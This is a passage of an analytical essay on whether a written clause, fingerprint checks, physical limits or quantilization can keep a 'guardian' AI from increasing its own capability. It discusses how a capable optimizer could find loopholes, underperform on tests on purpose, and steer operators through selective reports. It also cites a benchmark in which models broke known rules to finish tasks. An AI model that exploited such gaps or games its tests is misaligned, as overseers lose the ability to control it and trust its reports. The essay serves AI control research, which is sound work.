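Formal proof looks like a way to trust another system's reasoning without following every step. Suppose the guardian and its helper each take an action only after proving, in the same formal system S, that the action is safe. The guardian can't foresee every action the helper will consider, so it tries a general argument:

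1. The helper acts only when it has proved in S that the action is safe.
2. Everything that S proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the helper does will be safe.

The guardian can't prove the second step in S. To prove that S is right about the false statement 0 = 1, for example, the guardian would have to prove that S never proves 0 = 1, which means that S contains no contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove this about itself. Löb's theorem extends the result to any statement X, showing that S can prove "if S proves X, then X is true" only if S can already prove X. The guardian could therefore trust the helper's proofs only where the guardian could prove the same results itself.

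This causes the Löbian obstacle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff identified, which makes each agent in a series use a weaker theory than the agent before it. The clause forbids helpers to create anything, so the weakening would happen only once, between the guardian and its helper.

The obstacle remains for reasoners with limited memory and speed, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for them. Giving up certainty is more promising. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise proposes approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

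Approximate trust in each helper may not be enough for a guardian that uses many. If each of 500 helpers has a 99 per cent chance of staying within the cap, and their failures are independent, the chance that all 500 do so is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent.

Even a guardian that doesn't rely on formal proofs would be a poor judge of helpers that run on the same model, because it is likely to miss the same mistakes they do. If its goals gave it a strong enough reason to get a helper, it might also look for one that its own check would wrongly approve. Someone else should therefore approve the helpers.

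### How long an approval lasts

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second AI can't solve this problem, because a system able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own auditor. This is a serious difficulty for an overseer who has to judge everything the guardian might do, but less serious for simpler checks. A program that compares fingerprints or stops a helper after a fixed number of steps doesn't need general intelligence, and people can examine it thoroughly.

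Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no procedure can always determine whether a safety property that holds today will survive a system's next change to itself. An approval is certain to last only if the system's behaviour stops changing. That would severely restrict most AI systems, but the clause already keeps the guardian's weights and scaffold fixed between upgrades. As long as their fingerprints match, the makers' findings about those parts, including how capable they are, still apply. Fingerprints can't do this for the guardian's record of facts, which keeps growing, so the operators still have to repeat the capability tests with that record available.

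The clause needs additional rules for these checks. It should also require the guardian to refuse any helper program that hasn't been shown to be harmless. The guardian will then sometimes have to do without a harmless program, or wait while the operators test it, but a library of helpers approved in advance would reduce the delays.

When the operators approve the guardian, they must record a fingerprint of every file in it except its record of facts. They must compare these fingerprints with the running files before and after each case, using equipment that the guardian cannot alter. The guardian may start only helpers that the operators have approved, and no helper may run for more steps than its tests covered. The operators must treat a helper as exceeding the limit unless the tests and other evidence show that it stays within it. The guardian may supply evidence about helpers, but it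 may not approve them or change how the operators check them.

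## Whether a definition holds against a capable optimizer

With fingerprints and refusals in place, the operators can catch much of what the clause describes. The guardian might still become stronger in a way that the clause doesn't describe, and as a capable optimizer it should be good at finding such ways. A general argument that no definition will hold against such a system has four premises:

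1. A definition forbids a finite description of acts or results.
2. Other acts with nearly the same effect fall outside the description.
3. The system gains from greater capability.
4. A capable optimizer finds such acts.

If all four are true, the definition eventually fails, and it fails sooner against a system that searches better. Early drafts of the clause left gaps for rented computers and uncapped helpers, each of which needed a patch, and if the argument is right, there will always be more gaps to patch.

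### The nearest unblocked strategy

The argument is a version of one in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, which describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and organises files. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, so it plans to invent a new one. They forbid it to administer drugs at all, so it plans to pay people to do so. Each new plan changes the previous one only as much as is needed to avoid the penalty.

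The pattern arises because banning an act doesn't change the goal that led the AI to choose it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned act probably scored well on that goal, and similar acts are likely to score well too.

Arbital gives three preconditions. First, the system must choose acts for their consequences, or search in some similar way. Second, the setting must be too complicated for anyone to list every similar act. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that a programmer who bans the centre square can check that no other square works in almost the same way. Third, the makers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Chess programmers can do so by defining checkmate. A guardian clearly meets the first two conditions. It also meets the third, because its makers want to limit its capability and can measure capability only roughly.

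A commenter on the page accepts the reasoning but doubts that it matters much. The commenter argues that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of penalties, so the argument counts only against one bad design. The reply is that other designs, such as systems that choose whatever people would approve of, may search just as hard once fully specified. The commenter has a point about language models, whose goals come from training and may not drive a single-minded search. But a guardian built from a language model would still have to search hard for hidden projects.

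### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* describes the same difficulty for measurements. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens. The table applies each to a cap on test scores, where the score stands in for the capability the makers want to limit.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Under a cap |
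|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so the highest scorers disappoint. A basketball team chosen for height plays less well than its height suggests. | Of 1,000 plans, the one that seems to add least capability will usually add more than it seems to. |
| Causal | Changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. | Taking away the guardian's practice with the test format lowers its score but not its ability. |
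| Extremal | The measure works in familiar cases and fails in extreme ones. | A planning test designed for ordinary scaffolds says little about a very unusual one. |
| Adversarial | Somebody manipulates the measure. | The guardian does worse on purpose when it knows that it is taking a test. |

These problems tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger, so testing the clause on weaker systems could expose the milder failures and miss the worst ones. An adversary also has a reason to wait until testing ends before exploiting the clause.

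### Rules that refer to a purpose

Legal philosophers have long argued about whether a finite description can settle what a rule forbids. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) examines the best-known example, a rule against vehicles in a park, which H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated in 1958. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as cars, and a penumbra of uncertain ones, such as bicycles. Fuller answered that the words alone never decide a case. His counterexample was a working army truck that local people want to set on a pedestal as a war memorial.

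Hart later described such uncertainty as *open texture*, an idea from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains that we can't define such terms exhaustively because we can't describe every situation in which people will use them. Hart argues in his chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that laws have to refer mainly to classes of people, acts and things, so they can't avoid the problem by naming individual acts. He says they work because most people can recognise members of those classes. Some legal realists concluded that laws can't really be rules. Hart disagreed, as Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* recounts, and he seems right about park rules, where doubtful cases are rare.

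The word "improve" also has clear cases and doubtful ones. Retraining for a higher score is clearly an improvement, while correcting a bug that held the score down is debatable. Few visitors to a park design a machine so that it is unclear whether a ban on vehicles covers it. If one in a thousand of the guardian's acts were doubtful by accident, the operators could settle each case as it arose. But a guardian that gained from doubtful acts would look for them, and the proportion could become much larger.

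Many countries have a *general anti-avoidance rule* against schemes that comply with the wording of tax law but defeat its purpose. The British version, enacted in 2013, applies if it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement, and if no one could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action, given the policy behind the law, any contrived steps and any shortcomings in the law that the arrangement exploits. The court must take into account the opinion of an independent panel.

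The guardian's clause could include a similar rule:

> The purpose of this clause is to keep the guardian, and every system it contributes to, within the limit that the makers or operators last approved. The guardian may not do anything that would defeat this purpose, even if no other part of the clause covers it. If it is unclear whether an act would do so, the guardian must wait for the operators to decide. It may not try to influence their decision except by answering their questions truthfully.

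A clause with this addition no longer relies only on a finite description, so the first premise doesn't hold for it. Its weak point is now whoever interprets it, rather than its wording.

### Who interprets the purpose

The guardian has to interpret the rule first, because it decides which acts are doubtful enough to report. It would be judging its own acts, so the operators would need to review a sample of those it considered clearly permitted.

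Operators would make better final judges, but they would often depend on the guardian's account of the facts. They might have an hour to judge a plan, while a court can take years over a tax scheme, whose designers usually aren't far more intelligent than the judge. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a person's judgement would remain reliable for proposals heavily optimized to look good to that person. A guardian applies that kind of optimization when it submits the version of a plan most likely to win approval, even if every statement in the plan is true.

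The operators could use a separate AI model to screen more cases. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested AI judges on 500 scenarios and the 57 rules in OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. The judges were less likely to report a violation of a given rule when they saw all the rules than when they saw that rule alone. The guardian's clause now contains more than a dozen rules, so a judge model should probably consider them one at a time.

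Judging *why* the guardian did something is harder still. British tax law partly avoids the problem by asking what an observer could reasonably conclude from the arrangement. The operators could similarly ask whether a simpler act would have solved the case equally well. They could also give a copy of the guardian the same case, changed so that renting extra computers would add nothing to its other work. If the copy still rents them, the case alone was probably reason enough. But the copy might recognise the test, and its written reasoning might not reveal why it made its choice.

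Even if we knew the guardian's motives perfectly, a rule against acts done *only* to gain capability would almost never apply. A taxpayer may have no business reason for a contrived scheme, but a guardian that makes itself stronger to stop dangerous projects is sincerely doing its job. The new rule therefore refers to the purpose of the clause and makes no exception for good motives.

### Permitted acts and physical limits

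To counter the second premise, Arbital recommends listing what the system may do instead of what it may not. The guardian then may not do anything that nobody thought of. The clause already works this way for outside services and helpers. When such a list is wrong, the guardian usually loses a useful option, which is safer than gaining a dangerous one.

Permitted acts can still combine into something that the makers would have refused. With 20 permitted kinds of act, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten, too many for anyone to examine. The entries also leave room for interpretation. "Send a report to the operators" permits a report about anything, in any words. A form with fixed fields would leave less room, but it would also exclude observations that don't fit a field.

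Physical limits don't depend on how anyone interprets a word. If the guardian's building can draw only 10 megawatts, the guardian can't use 11 there, however it defines "computing power". If its weights fill two terabytes and its only outside connection carries one megabit per second, copying them out would take about six months, and the operators would have time to notice.

A physical limit works when every version of an unwanted act needs the same scarce resource, but many versions of self-improvement don't. An AI system could get around a limit on electricity by running more efficient software or using other people's computers. A slow connection can hold back a large file, but a useful training method might fit on a few pages. Physical limits therefore protect best against copying and large-scale computation, and they offer almost no protection against new ideas.

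### Whether the guardian has to want more

The third premise has theoretical support. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites a formal model in which the policies that earn the most reward tend to seek power, defined as the ability to achieve a randomly chosen goal. It also cites an argument that making long-term reward almost certain requires extensive control over threats, including threats from people. These results concern systems that come close to maximizing reward, and a system that optimizes less strongly might not behave this way. A guardian has a more immediate reason to gain capability, since a more capable guardian will usually stop more projects.

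The makers could try to build a guardian that accepts the purpose of the cap. Such a guardian would aim to keep its makers' findings true, so it would report a gap in the clause instead of exploiting it. The clause's exact wording would then matter much less.

The guardian has to accept the cap's purpose strongly enough to keep to it in an emergency. In the earlier example, an uncapped helper raised the value of the guardian's best option from 0.60 to 0.85, a gain of 0.25. If the guardian values keeping to the cap's purpose at 0.5, it refuses the helper. But if a rival has cut the guardian's chance of success to 0.1, the helper offers a gain of 0.75, and the same guardian builds it. Giving the cap a larger value only raises the gain needed for the guardian to breach it. It would be better for the guardian to rule out breaches before comparing its options, though somebody would still have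 to decide what counts as a breach.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes a milder change of motive, in which AI systems are trained to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such a system would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have the wrong goals, it might accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that would probably fail. This could help with a guardian that wanted resources for their own sake, but it should help less with a faithful guardian, which wants computers only to stop a rival.

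One commenter on Arbital's article about the known-algorithm agent argues that people have already lost once their AI does things they don't want. On this view, a cap would be unnecessary if the guardian accepts it and useless otherwise. But a guardian might accept the cap's purpose only most of the time, misunderstand part of it, or give it too little weight. Definitions and checks can prevent some of the resulting mistakes even if they couldn't stop a determined opponent.

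### Rule-breaking by current models

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models keep a rule that prevents them from finishing a task. It placed 12 openly available models in 97 simulated workplace scenarios, in each of which the model could complete the task or keep a rule, such as a requirement for a second signature, but not both. The person who had assigned the work was away and had no authority to lift the rule. To comply, the model had to leave the task unfinished and report back.

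The researchers varied two conditions. The model learned of the rule from either the user's instruction or an internal document. In half of these runs, it was also told to continue until it finished, with up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early. A program then checked whether the model had changed anything the rule protected.

| Where the rule appeared | Rule broken, no pressure to finish | Rule broken, with pressure to finish |
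|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When models broke the document rule, it was rarely because they had missed it. In 98.3 per cent of the violations under pressure, the rule had appeared before the model first used a work tool. In a sample that another AI model reviewed, 87 of 98 violators had written the rule down before acting. Most violators in the wider sample gave the user's goal as their reason for breaking it.

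Individual models differed widely from the averages. When the rule was in a document and there was no pressure, six models broke it in 50 to 66 per cent of runs and the other six in 0.5 to 6.2 per cent. Under pressure, the rates ranged from 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. A model can therefore be able to do the work without frequently breaking the rule.

The scenarios forced a conflict every time, so these rates don't show how often models break rules in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues tested no closed models from the leading companies and ran each combination only once. The violations required little ingenuity, so they are weak evidence for the fourth premise. They bear more on the third, because they show models putting their task ahead of a rule they know. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reports a related result. Most models,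 especially the most advanced, generally recognised what a request was meant to achieve, but some still chose an option that satisfied only its wording.

A guardian's task would put it under constant pressure to finish. Its makers should at least put the clause in its direct instructions and test it in cases where obeying would let a project escape. Lee and colleagues found that about half of the extra violations under pressure occurred before any reminder arrived, so a single order to succeed at all costs could cause much of the increase.

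### Whether a capped system searches well enough

The apparent weakness in the fourth premise is that the cap limits the search. In Arbital's story, each new round begins when the AI becomes more capable and thinks of options it had missed. A guardian whose cap holds can search only about as well as it could on the first day.

Before switching the guardian on, the makers could give copies of it the full computing allowance, ask them to find gaps in the clause, and repair whatever they found. If the copies found no more gaps, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, since Astra's failures on unsolved math problems were poor evidence that it could never solve them. A copy might also find a gap and not report it. New gaps would also appear later, when the operators upgraded the guardian or when companies began selling tools that didn't exist when the drafters wrote the clause.

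The reply to this objection is that a guardian AI has to outmatch every rival. If a hidden laboratory has found an exception in the export rules for computer chips, the guardian must find it too, which takes the same skill as finding an exception in the clause that prohibits its own self-improvement. Its makers can limit its skill at getting around restrictions, but a limit strict enough to protect the clause may leave it unable to do its job.

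A guardian can make up for some lack of ingenuity with resources. Arbital's discussion of the known-algorithm agent suggests that an organisation with far more computing power and a technical lead might stay ahead of a smaller competitor without self-improvement. Similarly, a guardian that can see every large electricity bill doesn't need to guess where a data centre is. It would need more ingenuity to find a rival that trained its system across thousands of small sites, each with an ordinary bill.

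The fourth premise therefore seems true of simple gaps for any guardian worth building. It is less certain for gaps that take great ingenuity to find. The makers can improve their chances by giving the guardian more information instead of more skill.

### Choosing at random from the best one per cent

A different response leaves the guardian's abilities alone and changes how it chooses. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to a maximiser. It chooses as follows:

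1. The designers supply a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each act under ordinary behaviour, such as that of a careful human investigator.
2. The system ranks the acts by how well they serve its goal.
3. It keeps the best fraction q, measured by base probability, and discards the rest.
4. It picks one of the remaining acts at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

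A maximiser would simply take the act at the top of the list. The quantilizer picks that act only occasionally, because it is competing with everything else in the best fraction. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the bound:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Here D(a) is the probability of act a under ordinary behaviour, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. Suppose a loophole act has a one-in-a-million chance under ordinary behaviour. If the guardian chooses at random from the best 1 per cent, the chance rises to at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, or one in ten thousand. Better search alone can't raise it above that bound, which doesn't depend on how well the guardian ranks its options. This addresses the fourth premise more directly than a cap on search ability does.

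A similar bound applies to harm that the goal does not measure. If ordinary behaviour causes $1 of unmeasured harm per decision on average, choosing from the best 1 per cent causes at most $100 per decision on average.

Carey shows that the bound on harm holds only if unmeasured benefits are also limited. Suppose one ordinary act in 100 does 99 units of unmeasured harm, and each of the others does 1 unit of unmeasured good. The average unmeasured effect of ordinary behaviour is then zero, so it looks harmless. If the harmful acts also rank highest on the stated goal, the quantilizer chooses one every time. Larger unmeasured benefits could offset even larger harms in the average.

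Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading goals: driving a car between two hills, controlling a hopping robot and playing video pinball. The quantilizers did better on the true goal than systems trained to maximise the misleading one. But they did substantially better than imitating the human demonstrations only for the hopping robot, and only with the best 1 per cent. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation.

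### Where the bound weakens

The bound applies to a single choice, but a guardian makes many. If it makes 10,000 separate decisions, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a loophole act, the probability of at least one such act is about 63 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent under ordinary behaviour.

Quantilizing each step of a plan separately can remove the protection. Suppose exploiting a loophole takes three steps, each with a 1 in 100 chance under ordinary behaviour, so the whole plan has a one-in-a-million chance. If the guardian chooses from the best 1 per cent of whole plans, that chance can rise at most a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand. If it chooses each step from the best 1 per cent, every step can become certain, which makes the whole plan certain. Carey's experiments avoid this by treating a complete policy as a single act. For a guardian, that would mean choosing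 a policy for its whole mission from a distribution of policies that people already trust.

Nobody has written down such a distribution. The designers could train a model to imitate trustworthy people, but Cohen and colleagues show why this may fail in new situations. They study a related method that penalises a system for straying from such an imitation. A cautious imitator can't rule out everything those people would never do, because it hasn't seen them in those situations. If it assigns a probability of one in a thousand, instead of one in a million, to an act that exploits a loophole, a 1 per cent quantilizer could choose that act a tenth of the time.

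More training data removes this problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found. A guardian would face such an event whenever a rival used a new kind of chip. Cohen and colleagues found some evidence of the effect in a language model, though they say current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. A guardian could also ask for help, if its operators answered before the rival finished.

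The base distribution might also give self-improvement a high probability. MIRI notes that a quantilizer can avoid delegating to a maximiser if this is very unlikely under the base distribution. But thousands of engineers now build more capable AI systems as their ordinary work. A model that imitated them would often do the same, so the designers would have to remove such acts from the base distribution, which again requires a definition of self-improvement. A quantilizer also has no special reason to remain one. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it might not preserve its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

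The bound limits good acts as much as bad ones. If only one ordinary plan in 100,000 would stop a very clever rival, a 1 per cent quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking such a plan. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing makes an imitator more powerful only by making it less safe, and that it takes a lot of computing power for the benefit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also predicts that uniformly weaker optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

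Quantilizing may suit some of a guardian's decisions better than others. One of the best 1 per cent of ordinary plans is probably good enough for a routine search of customs records. The guardian could make decisions like that in large batches and count each batch as one choice. It would need to search harder for plans against its strongest rivals, and the operators could review those plans individually.

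### Which parts of the clause fail first

Some parts of the amended clause hold up better than others under the four premises. A part is likely to fail early if its wording leaves many borderline cases, the operators can't see most of the relevant acts, and the guardian gains a great deal by getting around it. The table lists the parts in the order they would probably fail.

| Part of the clause | Why it fails or holds |
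|---|---|
| The ban on contributing to stronger systems | "Argument" and "would have expected" are open to dispute, the acts happen among outsiders, and the possible gain is the largest |
| The purpose rule and the operators' approvals | They cover unforeseen acts, but they rely on people's judgement of cases that the guardian describes |
| The lines between facts and skills, and between programs for evidence and programs for the model | The operators can inspect every item, but doubtful items never run out |
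| The tests against the reference copy | They cover every route to greater capability, but only for listed skills and only if the guardian tries its best |
| The computing allowance | It holds on machines that the operators meter and is weaker elsewhere |
| The fingerprints of weights and scaffold | They leave almost nothing to interpret, and the equipment is outside the guardian's control |

The ban on contributions is the most exposed because no exact test can replace its wording. The operators can fingerprint a file but not a conversation between the guardian and an official who later funds a laboratory. They could replace the open-ended rule with a short permitted list by letting the guardian communicate only with them, but it could then no longer question suspects or warn a government directly.

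The exemption for reports would remain, and it is a weak point even in a guardian that communicates only with its operators. Even if every report is accurate, the choice of facts can steer the operators towards the upgrade the guardian would have chosen. The operators can reduce this influence by deciding in advance which questions every report must answer and by investigating some cases without the guardian.

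The more exact parts also depend on the less exact ones. The guardian can't alter the equipment that compares its fingerprints, but a stronger system built by an outside company might be able to. The computing allowance and the tests wouldn't apply to that system. A single failure of the ban on contributions could therefore defeat the rest of the clause while the guardian's own files still matched their fingerprints.
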